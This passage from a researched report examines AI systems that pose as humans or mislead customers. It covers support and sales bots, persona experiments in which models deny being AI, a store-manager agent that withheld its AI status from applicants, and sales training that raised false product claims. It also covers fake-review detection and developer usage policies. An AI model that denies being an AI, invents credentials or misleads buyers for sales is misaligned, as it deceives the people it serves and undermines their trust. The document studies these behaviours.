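The company also published unflattering details, including that its model kept posing as a person when talking to people in acute distress. A company interested only in good publicity would have left that out, which makes the rest of the account easier to believe.

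There is more reason to be cautious about the claim of success. Anthropic says it banned the accounts it attributed to the operation, including those of the studio's employees. It does not say whether the studio came back or moved its personas to another company's model. In the same publication, it admits that an operator in an unrelated case regained access within days of being banned in May 2026. The studio had already written thousands of characters, so it would have had a strong reason to try to regain access too.

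OpenAI estimates that the fake agency was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but this estimate is based mainly on what the scammers typed. OpenAI says it could not verify their claims, which scam workers who report to a supervisor have reason to exaggerate.

### Support desks and sales calls

The known cases at ordinary businesses are smaller, and the intent behind them is harder to judge. In April 2025 users of Cursor, a programming assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, found that switching devices logged them out. Customer support told them by email, under the name "Sam", that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam was a bot and had made up the policy. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions before the company's co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit.

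The policy was an error that lost Cursor goodwill, but somebody presumably chose to give the bot a human name. The name made the error worse, because a customer who knows that a bot is answering may double-check a strange claim, while a new policy announced by a member of staff sounds official. eWeek reported that a security update had caused the logouts and that Cursor now labels support replies written by AI.

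Goldman does not name the model behind Sam. Its developer could have read the email as it went out without noticing anything wrong, because only Cursor knew its login rules. The same is true of Goldman's comparison case, Air Canada's chatbot, which told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. The developer could, however, in principle have found the name "Sam" in the system prompt, unless Cursor's email software added it afterwards, much as AdVon's staff added authors to finished reviews.

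In February 2026, callers to Olive, the phone assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, reported that it asked for their date of birth and then started talking about a mother or an uncle born in the same year. At first this seemed to be a language model malfunctioning. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) put the most serious allegation in its headline, but the claim to be human appears to rest on a single post on X, whose author was relaying their mother's account of a call. In another customer's account, quoted in Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*, Olive joked that its uncle was one of the first fuel cells and that this may be where it gets its energy. An assistant meant to pass as a person would be unlikely to make that joke. Another caller described fake typing noises to fellow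 users, according to Wilson in the newsletter The Sizzle, and these are harder to dismiss as a sign that Olive was presented as a person.

Woolworths said that an employee had written the birthday lines several years earlier to make Olive more personal, and that it had now removed them. Olive dates from 2018, and the upgrade with Google that the company had just announced to investors had not yet launched. Google's cloud technology already ran Olive's voice, but by Woolworths' account it did not generate the lines about a mother. *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), a University of Sydney commentary, argues that companies cannot outsource accountability to an algorithm. In this case an employee had written the lines, so no model developer was responsible for them.

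People who receive an unexpected sales call have less reason to suspect a bot than people who ring a supermarket helpline. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (May 2026) describes a call that an ABC radio host in Brisbane received from "Daniel", a supposed real estate assistant. The system did not disclose at the start that Daniel was not a person, and she needed several minutes to realise it. A developer with access to the transcript would have seen an ordinary sales pitch from a caller with an ordinary first name. To object, the developer would have had to notice that the disclosure was missing, which is harder than noticing a false statement.

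Bland AI, a San Francisco firm, sells automated callers for sales and customer support. According to NDTV, Wired found in 2024 that Bland's bot could pretend to be human and could lie without being instructed to. By June 2026, Bland's platform ran only on voice models the company had built itself, according to Fortune (2026). Bland is therefore both the developer and the intermediary, and in principle it can examine a misleading call in both roles, so the argument that a developer sees too little to be answerable does not apply to it. Its customers remain responsible for their part because they still decide whom to call and what to sell.

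Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave when they have real money and authority, opened Andon Market in San Francisco on 10 April 2026 with an agent called Luna as its manager. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, though nobody seems to have instructed it to conceal this. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs flagged the non-disclosure as behaviour that needed guardrails.

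If no instruction or script caused the omission, it came largely from the model's default behaviour. Only Anthropic can change that default for all its customers at once, though Andon Labs can fix the problem in its one shop by adding a sentence to the system prompt. Andon Labs noticed the omission because it had opened the shop to find such problems. An employer that simply wanted shop assistants might have hired for months without noticing it.

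## Field measurements: AI-written reviews and articles

Reporters found the invented authors by following up suspicions, so their cases are weak evidence about ordinary newspapers. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected as many new articles as they could between June and September 2025. They gathered 186,507 from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers and ran each one through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates from the wording whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and another 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing, about 9.1% in total. That combined share was 9.3% at papers with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

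The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any mention of AI. Seven had one, so 96.5% of the authors disclosed nothing. The researchers put the figure for publishers at 94%. Twelve of the 200 newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI use, two had one that banned it, and the researchers found no policy for the rest.

Failing to disclose AI use is less serious than inventing an author. A reporter who attends a council meeting and has a chatbot tidy up her account was still there, and her byline is real. Russell and colleagues cannot tell what AI contributed to the mixed articles, which may include many like hers. Accuracy is a more immediate worry. The researchers checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written, and found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. Presumably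 no editor wanted those errors, so they are more like the garden-tool shop's warranty promise than the invented author Drew Ortiz.

Disclosure is no better among self-published books. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of 14,419 genre-fiction titles on Amazon, in which none of the books with substantial AI text disclosed it.

### How a detector assigns a label

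Pangram is a language model trained on examples of human and AI writing. It cuts a text into segments, gives each a probability of being AI-written, and combines these into an overall score and label. It labels a text "mixed" if it classifies some segments as AI-written and others as human-written with high confidence. Another detector, Binoculars, needs no labelled examples. It measures how improbable a text is according to one language model and compares this with how improbable a second model's predictions are according to the first. AI-written text tends to score low.

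Someone has to choose the detector score at which a text counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI texts but also flags more human ones. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector flags, and the sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it catches.

When AI text is rare, even a small false-positive rate can inflate its estimated share and mislabel many human writers. Suppose a shopping site has 10,000 reviews and AI wrote 200 of them, or 2%. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% catches 160. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 98 of the 9,800 human reviews. The total of 258 flagged reviews puts the apparent AI share at 2.6%, and people wrote more than a third of them. If the false-positive rate is really 4.5%, the detector flags 441 human reviews, and the apparent share rises to 6%, three times the true share.

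Anyone who knows both error rates can undo the distortion:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the second case this gives (6.01 − 4.5) ÷ (80 − 4.5), or 2%. But an analyst who wrongly believes that the false-positive rate is 1% will get 6.3%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected 6.01%.

AI detectors can produce more false positives on web pages than on test texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of Open Pangram, a free version of the Pangram detector, to produce 1% false positives on test texts. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text was online. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have caused them.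 After correcting for false positives and for AI text that detectors miss, they estimate that 24% of all web pages, and 33% of English-only ones, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same detector and web archive but put the share of AI-written English pages at 10% in July. They did not correct for errors, and they appear to have set a stricter threshold, since they flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021. Both studies were careful, yet their results differ threefold, which is a good reason to distrust any single percentage in this field.

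The newspaper figure is more reliable than most. Russell and colleagues used Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker reports a false-positive rate of 0.001% on news. In their own test, the rate was higher but still low. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT's release, or 0.1%. If it wrongly flagged human-written articles in the study at that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged articles would be false positives.

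Those opinion pieces came from three prestigious national papers, though, and local news may be harder to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged far more pre-ChatGPT essays when "mixed" labels counted as AI use. The newspaper audit's 5.2% of articles labelled AI-generated is therefore a safer figure than the 9.1% that includes mixed articles. GPTZero, a competing detector, classified 108 of 500 articles as human-written that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. Some of the audit's authors also work for Pangram's maker.

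### Reviews on shopping and travel sites

AI use is much harder to measure in reviews than in articles because reviews are short, and detectors do worst on short texts. The average Trustpilot review has 33 words, while the published error rates that Visokay and colleagues cite for Open Pangram cover only texts of 50 words or more.

The main figure for Amazon comes from Pangram's maker, which has an interest in finding AI text. Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, ran the company's detector on 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products, and it flagged 909. Spero, who also co-wrote the newspaper audit, gives no error rate for these reviews. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews, about 300 of the 909 would be human-written.

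*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) studies 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 without using text detectors. Trustpilot marks a review as verified if it can link it to a confirmed transaction or experience, so a business that posts AI-written fakes will mostly have to post them unverified. If such fakes are common, a better or cheaper model should change the unverified reviews more than the verified ones. The paper compares the two groups in the week before and the week after ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut a price.

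After these dates, the average rating in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about a third of a percentage point. New models, rather than price cuts, accounted for the change. Lerman and colleagues think businesses may be using AI more to attack rivals than to praise themselves, but they concede that Trustpilot may be better at removing the self-praise than the attacks.

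This is suggestive, but better chatbots also make it easier for disappointed customers to complain. The researchers expected AI-written reviews to be more alike, but they found no significant change in the similarity or length of the texts. The method also can't estimate how many reviews AI wrote, because it detects only the change around each date.

Italy's temporary restriction on ChatGPT in 2023 allowed a similar comparison. *Hotel reviews changed when ChatGPT became available, study of Italian ban finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how Weilong Gu and Martin Spann compared Tripadvisor reviews of 1,930 Italian hotels with those of 2,979 hotels in four countries without the restriction. Access to ChatGPT was associated with more reviews, longer reviews and more extreme opinions. This is consistent with ChatGPT making reviews easier to write, but it would do so for both honest guests and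 dishonest reviewers.

Tripadvisor removed more than 214,000 reviews in 2024 because it suspected AI-generated content, according to Tourism Update's *AI reviews fuel distrust in travel platforms*. The reviews covered 101,411 properties, an average of about two each. The average would be higher if hotels had ordered fakes in bulk, although it could hide a few that did. For app stores, the evidence comes mainly from companies that sell fraud detection. A director at one of them, DoubleVerify, told Fortune (2024) that AI was letting fake reviews grow much faster, but the claim doesn't include the share of reviews that are AI-written.

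### AI-written versus fake

Spero found that 93% of the flagged Amazon reviews had a "Verified Purchase" badge. Most may have come from real buyers who asked a chatbot for help, as with the blender complaint, or from people whom sellers paid to buy the product and post praise. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, against 59% of the others, but this fits either explanation because satisfied customers also use chatbots. Who wrote the reviews matters a great deal for responsibility, since a happy buyer who used a chatbot has deceived nobody about her experience. Spero says it doesn't matter, because the result may be inaccurate anyway. The FTC's rule does not ban AI-generated reviews as such, though Spero's post calls them illegal in the United States.

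The high share of badges also raises doubts about the Trustpilot study, which depends on verified reviews being mostly free of AI. It does not invalidate the study, because the two sites verify reviews differently.

The platforms have different rules for AI-written reviews. Amazon and Trustpilot said in 2024 that they would accept AI-assisted reviews of genuine experiences, while Yelp required reviewers to write their own text, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* Yelp could therefore remove an honest review that Amazon would keep, so the platforms' counts of removed AI reviews measure different things.

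Counts of fake reviews also include many written by humans. A 2023 British government study estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake, whether written by a paid human or a machine. Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and its software finds most of these through suspicious behaviour, such as bursts of coordinated posting. That seems better than judging the prose, because fake reviews from paid humans and chatbots can leave the same traces in an account's history.

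### Whether people or machines can spot a generated review

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 people in Britain 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half came from Amazon. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the other half from product descriptions, with instructions to vary the length, use slang and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. Participants marked each review as real or fake and were right 50.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They marked 64% of the generated reviews as real and 34% of the Amazon reviews as fake. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, and the more confident participants were no more accurate.

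Participants were most suspicious of praise, and caught generated reviews with high ratings far more often than those with low ratings. A fake one-star review of a competitor was therefore the most likely to go undetected. If businesses have noticed this, it would help to explain the Trustpilot result.

Meng and colleagues gave the same task to seven language models, including o1 itself. None scored above 50%. Together they caught only 9% of the generated reviews, and one of them, Grok-3, classified all 50 reviews as real. These were general chatbots from early 2025 with no special training for the task, so the result does not extend to purpose-built detectors. For *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (2026), Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach trained a detector on machine-written reviews of businesses on Google. It scored 99.98% on held-out reviews from the same collection, using a measure that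 combines false alarms and misses. It did worse on a different collection, a test closer to what a platform faces when a seller switches models or rewrites the prompt.

Meng's participants saw only the review and the product. A platform also has the purchase record, the account's history and the timing of other posts, so it can detect fake reviews that no reader could. The experiment gives little support to the idea that shoppers should protect themselves.

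### Whose model and whose decision

In these studies, Pangram's labels do not identify which developer's model wrote a text. The Trustpilot study comes closest, because it times its comparisons to OpenAI's announcements, but it can't attribute any review to an OpenAI model. These studies therefore can't show whether one developer's models write more fake reviews than another's.

The newspaper audit gives some evidence of who decided to use AI. Pangram flagged more than 15% of articles at papers owned by Boone Newsmedia and under 1% at Hearst's. At Advance Publications it flagged 81% of weather reports, for which the company discloses AI use. Patterns across a whole chain suggest a decision by management. But Russell and colleagues also followed ten experienced reporters who used AI heavily. The flagged share of their work rose from zero before ChatGPT to 40% in 2025, and to 90% for one of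 them. None told readers, and their editors may not have known either. In another article, which Pangram labelled human-written, the AI text was apparently a quotation supplied by a source.

The researchers rightly refuse to infer anyone's intent from a detector's label. They found one newspaper, the Argonaut, that seemed to consist entirely of AI-generated articles under AI reporter personas. The labels drew their attention to it, but they had to search for the staff by hand, and they found no trace of them. A detector is probably most useful here for helping investigators decide where to look.

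Developers, by contrast, may see the request for a review but not what happens to the text afterward. Smith's *The Growing AI Conundrum* recounts that two FTC commissioners raised this objection in the case of the writing tool Rytr. They said that a consumer could use it to write an honest review, and that the complaint did not allege that any draft had appeared online. To connect a model with a deception, someone would have to match a platform's confirmed fakes against the developer's logs before the developer deletes those logs.

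## Experiments: what firms gain by hiding AI, and whether models go along

A business that gives its chatbot a staff photograph presumably expects to earn more that way. The best-known measurement of the gain is older than today's language models. In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a human or a chatbot. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Some of those the chatbot called learned at the start that it was a machine, some learned later, and some never did.

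The undisclosed bot sold as well as proficient workers and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. In the journal version, *Machines vs. Humans*, disclosure before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. For every 100 sales the undisclosed bot made, it would have made about 20 with disclosure, and an inexperienced worker would have made about 25. Wages aside, a company that had to disclose its bot would have done slightly better with inexperienced workers.

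Customers who knew they were talking to a bot found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to subjective prejudice, because the bot was objectively competent. If four in five buyers drop out when they learn they are talking to a bot, that fact evidently matters to their decision, even if their reasons are poor and disclosure penalises a good product. Someone who bought only because she thought the caller was a person has lost a choice, even if the product was worth the price.

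The penalty was smaller when disclosure came late in the process and when customers had used AI before. Late disclosure is a poor remedy, because it protects sales by telling people when the information is least useful to them. The penalty is probably smaller now, since far more people have used a chatbot than in 2019. The study also covers only one company and unsolicited calls about money, which people are wary of anyway. Someone who rings a supermarket for its opening hours may not care whether a person or an AI answers. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size, but even a quarter of the measured penalty would give a call centre a strong motive to hide its use of AI. The developer has little such motive, because its fee is much the same either way.

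### Asking "Jane" whether she is human

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, March 2026), a paper from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested what happens when a user does ask. The researchers put 20 versions of the question to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. They ran each version ten times with each of 35 system prompts, for a total of 7,000 trials per model.

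There were four kinds of prompt. One told the model to act as a helpful assistant. Another gave it a simple human persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane. The other two used the persona with an added instruction, which was never to break character in one and never to say she was an AI in the other.

As helpful assistants, most of the models admitted to being AI almost every time. With the simple persona, most admitted it less than 50% of the time, although the persona contained no instruction to hide anything. Orders to stay in character and longer descriptions of the persona lowered the rate further. When the prompt forbade Jane to say she was an AI, every model admitted it in fewer than 1.5% of text conversations.

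Some of the remaining answers were evasions rather than lies, such as "kinda deep for me", but Gausen and colleagues counted these as failures too. They did not count a model as deceptive for playing a part. "Are you my girlfriend?" is about a role, which software can take on in a story, whereas "Are you a human?" has only one true answer. This distinction is sensible because it lets people enjoy a fictional companion and still check what it is.

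The researchers also tried a simple remedy, a sentence at the top of the prompt telling the model always to disclose when asked. When a later line forbade disclosure, the disclosure rate stayed below 25%. An intermediary that hosts chatbots for many businesses could add such a sentence to all their prompts, but on this evidence it would not stop a business determined to deceive.

### Invented careers

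An earlier study, *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep 2025), examined a less direct question. Sixteen models with published weights were each told, in separate conditions, that they were a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner or a classical musician. Two control conditions gave them no human identity. Each model had 50 conversations in each of the six conditions, always with the same four questions about its knowledge and its limits, starting with how it had acquired that knowledge. One of the sixteen, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, also classified all 19,200 answers, including its own, by whether the model had directly or indirectly acknowledged being an AI.

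In the control conditions, models disclosed that they were AI in 99.8% to 99.9% of answers. With a professional persona, the average fell to 36.2%, ranging from 2.8% to 74.2% across models, and bigger models were not reliably more honest. Models disclosed in 60.1% of answers as a financial advisor and 24.0% as a neurosurgeon.

These rates are not comparable with the ones for Jane, because nobody asked the neurosurgeon whether it was a machine. A model that discusses anatomy without mentioning that it is an AI has not denied being one. Some models went much further, though. The prompt had supplied 25 years of experience at top medical centres, and in one conversation the model added medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. Laura Brandt's twenty years of testing appliances are the same sort of claim. A deployer needs only to describe a persona briefly, and the model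 may invent the details of its career.

In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon and varied the wording of the prompt:

| Change to the neurosurgeon prompt | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| An added instruction always to prioritise honesty | 26.2% |
| An added instruction to answer honestly if asked about its true nature | 66.6% |

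The general appeal to honesty had little effect, but the specific sentence nearly tripled disclosure and let the model keep its role. Disclosure rose by more than ten percentage points in twelve of the sixteen models, though the change ranged from a drop of 8 points to a gain of 89.5.

A chatbot given only a plain persona, such as a shop assistant named Emma, may well deny being an AI. This tendency comes from the developer's training, but the shop can discover it in a minute by asking Emma whether she is an AI, and can often reduce it by adding a sentence to the prompt. A shop that orders Emma to conceal that she is an AI cannot plead ignorance. In that case, the complaint against the developer is that it sold a model that obeys such an order more than 98% of the time.

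Gausen and colleagues want developers to build disclosure into the model, through training or through filters that come with it. Labels on a website are up to the deployer, and a dishonest deployer will leave them off. The researchers describe honest answers from the model as the one safeguard a deployer cannot simply remove, although their own results show that deployers could remove it with one line of text. Better training might change that for models that run on the developer's servers, but it would do less for published weights, which a user can retrain. A deployer could also, with some effort, write software that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to an AI and sends a stock answer before the model sees the question. Disclosure on request also does nothing for people who never think to ask, such as most of those who get a convincing phone call.

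Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones could do better or worse. All of Diep's models had published weights. Gausen and colleagues tested single questions in English, whereas a real customer might ask repeatedly and with growing alarm after a week of messages. Claude still kept up human personas on the dating apps in April 2026, but that evidence comes from a commercial network rather than a controlled test.

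### Deception that nobody ordered

In the persona tests, someone wrote the persona. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) instead examines whether commercial pressure can make a model mislead customers when its instructions tell it not to. El and Zou use the title phrase to mean competitive success that sacrifices honesty and safety.

El and Zou used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and 1,024 descriptions of electronics from Amazon. For each product, each model wrote competing one-paragraph sales pitches, under an instruction to encourage purchases "while staying true to the provided description". Twenty simulated customers chose the pitch they would buy from. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini played all of them, using different biographies from a collection of characters. They then trained each model further on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version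 of the training, the models also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

Afterwards the trained and untrained models competed on 1,024 new products. GPT-4o checked their pitches for unfair or deceptive practices, and human annotators agreed with 18 of the 20 verdicts they reviewed. One trained pitch praised the "soft and flexible silicone material" of a watch case, although the product description did not mention silicone.

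The abstract gives a 6.3% increase in sales together with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for the same model, Llama, but they come from different versions of the training. The 6.3% means that the trained model won about 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one, where 50% would be a draw; it does not measure revenue. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or roughly three more misleading pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o graded each set of pitches three times, and in two of the three rounds it flagged 2.54% for both the trained and the untrained model.

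That alone would be weak evidence, but El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The table gives the results of the second version of the training for both groups.

| Model | Simulated customers | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
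| Qwen | With biographies | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama | With biographies | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen | With demographic profiles | 57.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama | With demographic profiles | 57.1% | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The last row is the most convincing, since the trained model did worse in every round of grading than the untrained model did in any. By contrast, in the row above it, Qwen's sales improved more than in any other case here and it misled hardly more often, so selling well does not seem to require dishonesty. The results suggest that training on sales can make a model somewhat less truthful even when the prompt asks for accuracy.

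Using a language model as the customers is a serious weakness, because a real buyer may know that the watch case is rubber. El and Zou therefore showed 49 pairs of pitches to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This confirms that the pitches appeal to humans, but doesn't establish that the false claims are the reason.

Nobody in this experiment wanted a lie about silicone. A company that trained its sales bot the same way could honestly say that it had instructed the bot in writing to be truthful and never told it otherwise, but it would also have chosen sales as the only measure of success. The deployer is in the best position to catch false claims because it holds the product facts and can check pitches against them. Once a business knows that this kind of training leads to false claims, skipping the check begins to look deliberate. Even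 without training a model, a shop that generates ten descriptions of every product and keeps whichever sells best is also selecting for appeal without regard to truth, although El and Zou did not test this.

The same pressure could plausibly produce undisclosed chatbots. If a bot loses most of its sales by disclosing that it is a bot, as happened in 2019, a bot that learns from its sales figures could learn not to disclose it.

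Developers have some control when the training runs on their own systems. El and Zou also tried to train gpt-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's checks rejected the job on election speeches as unsafe but allowed the sales job. OpenAI could therefore tell what a customer was training a model to do, and had decided to restrict training for election speeches but not for sales.

### Fake reviews and authors on request

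OpenAI's o1, a leading model of its day, wrote the fake reviews for the shopping experiment by Meng and colleagues. However, the experiment studied readers and did not measure how often a model refuses to write such reviews. Refusal rates might also differ between o1 and its successors. The closest evidence on invented authors is the neurosurgeon's imaginary residency.

Refusals would be hard to interpret in any case. A request for a five-star blender review in the voice of a busy mother could come from a busy mother, a novelist, a researcher like Meng or a dishonest seller. A model that refuses fails the first three. The mattress shop's order for forty reviews from forty imaginary buyers has far fewer innocent explanations, and a model that treats both requests the same way is either too permissive or too strict. A fair test would therefore include both kinds of request and score the model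 on how well it distinguishes them. A dishonest customer could still split the order into forty separate requests.

### What a deployer may instruct

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and they use these documents to guide training. The documents are separate from the contractual rules that customers accept. OpenAI calls a business that builds on its models a "developer". In most of the cases here, that business is the deployer.

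OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within what remains. A test item from OpenAI shows how much authority this gives the business. The system prompt tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and when a user asks for three to choose from, the correct response is still one haiku.

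OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguished root-level rules from defaults, which businesses or users could override. A root-level ban on personas claiming to be human would therefore bind every deployer, whereas a deployer could override a default ban with a system prompt. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and does. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

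Anthropic's rule, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, is that Claude should "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI persona. The same sentence also forbids deceiving people into thinking they are talking with a person. A garden-tool shop may therefore give its bot a cheerful persona named Emma, but may not have Emma tell a worried customer that she is human, or lead customers who never ask to believe it. The shop manager Luna, which told job applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, followed the rule against denying it but arguably broke the rule against deception.

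It can be hard to judge whether a user is "sincerely" asking if they are talking to a human. Someone who has set up a story and asks a character whether she is human may simply be playing along, while a user of a dating app asks in earnest. As with the two apps that offered Maya, the model may be unable to tell them apart. Askell and colleagues mostly want Claude to use judgment in such situations instead of fixed rules, and here Claude can at least compare the harm each mistake would do. Breaking character spoils a moment of a story that the role-player can then resume, while a false "yes, I'm real" can lead a lonely person to lose money and spend months on misplaced affection. This is a good reason to disclose when in doubt.

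Neither company promises that its models follow these documents. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). Askell and colleagues say that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), OpenAI tested how well several of its models follow its Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered all the text-related parts of the Spec as it stood in March. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, the top scorer, also did the grading. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because a trivial lapse of style counts as much as a dangerous one. The tests used simple everyday requests and made no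 attempt to trick the models, so the scores don't show what happens when a deployer orders Jane to lie. The published results are also broken down only by section of the Spec, with no separate rate for denying being an AI.

Even if models followed Anthropic's rule on denial perfectly, it would not help someone reading an article attributed to an invented expert, because the reader has nobody to ask. OpenAI's values of minimising harm and of care cover more in principle, since they extend to the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions and the circumstances of those affected. A model could apply these values if asked to invent a NASA career to print beside an article, but it could hardly apply them to AdVon's requests for product reviews, which may never have mentioned a false author.

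## Usage policies and the record of their enforcement

A developer can close a mattress shop's account for having its model write forty fake reviews, even if the model agreed to write them. The developer's usage policy covers both the model's output and what the customer does with it. A model has no reason to refuse a request to list a vacuum cleaner's drawbacks, but a vendor who then posts the answer as a review by "Damon Ward" may be breaking the contract.

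### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in force since 12 November 2026 lists fake reviews and "bots that claim to be human" as examples of prohibited deception. It bans fake personas that mislead people about who wrote something, but allows clearly disclosed fiction, parody and satire. Two other clauses fit the byline cases, although nobody has shown that the companies involved used Claude. Customers may not misrepresent professional credentials, as Brown Brothers did with its invented NASA engineer. They also may not market or sell deceptive campaigns as a service, which comes close to describing AdVon's business.

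OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are much shorter on the subject. They prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and give no examples. A fake review is plainly a form of deceit, and OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), which covers an agent that carries out tasks on websites, explicitly prohibits "false reviews or testimonials" and concealing the role of AI in an interaction. The general policy, however, does not require a business to disclose that its chatbot is an AI. A bot called Emma that never claims to be human, and is never asked whether it is, would break Anthropic's rules but might be within OpenAI's. OpenAI does forbid customers to imply that an AI holds professional credentials, so a clinic that used the neurosurgeon persona from Diep's experiment would violate its policy.

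The table adds the rules from Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), an earlier version of the current policy.

| Subject | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False authors and identities | General ban on deceit and impersonation | Ban on presenting the model's output as human-generated | Ban on fake personas that mislead people about who wrote something |
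| Fake reviews | No separate rule in the general policy | Ban on "deceptive or misleading comments or reviews" | Ban, with fake reviews as a named example |
| Telling people they face an AI | No stated duty in the general policy | Duty for automated services such as chatbots | Duty for all consumer-facing chatbots and agents, at the start of each session or in the interface |

Anthropic's disclosure requirement has become more specific since 2023, and now mentions AI agents and specifies when or where the notice must appear. It sets no standard for size or wording, so a line of pale text under the chat window might be enough. The old rule was stricter about written text in one respect, because it prohibited presenting any output as human-generated. A bakery owner who signed her own name to a newsletter that Claude had written would arguably have broken it. The current version targets fake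 personas and false attribution.

The policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to Anthropic's products, including customers who use Claude through a cloud company. If Claude were the model behind Laura Brandt, the policy would cover the vendor who invented her but apparently not the website that bought her guide, because the website submits no inputs. Even if Anthropic banned the vendor, the website could order its next guide from another supplier.

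OpenAI has changed how it controls customers' use of its models more than its wording on deception. According to the changelog in its policy, the company used to review customers' applications. In October 2022 it let businesses launch without waiting for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register applications and relied on monitoring instead. The current ban on deceit has the same wording as in OpenAI's *Usage policies* of October 2025, and the *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists no change on deception. The latest version again requires prior approval, but only for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. That would cover resellers like those that passed the dating studio's requests to Claude. A vendor that builds a writing tool on a model, as AdVon may have done, still needs no approval.

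### Thirty policies in 2024

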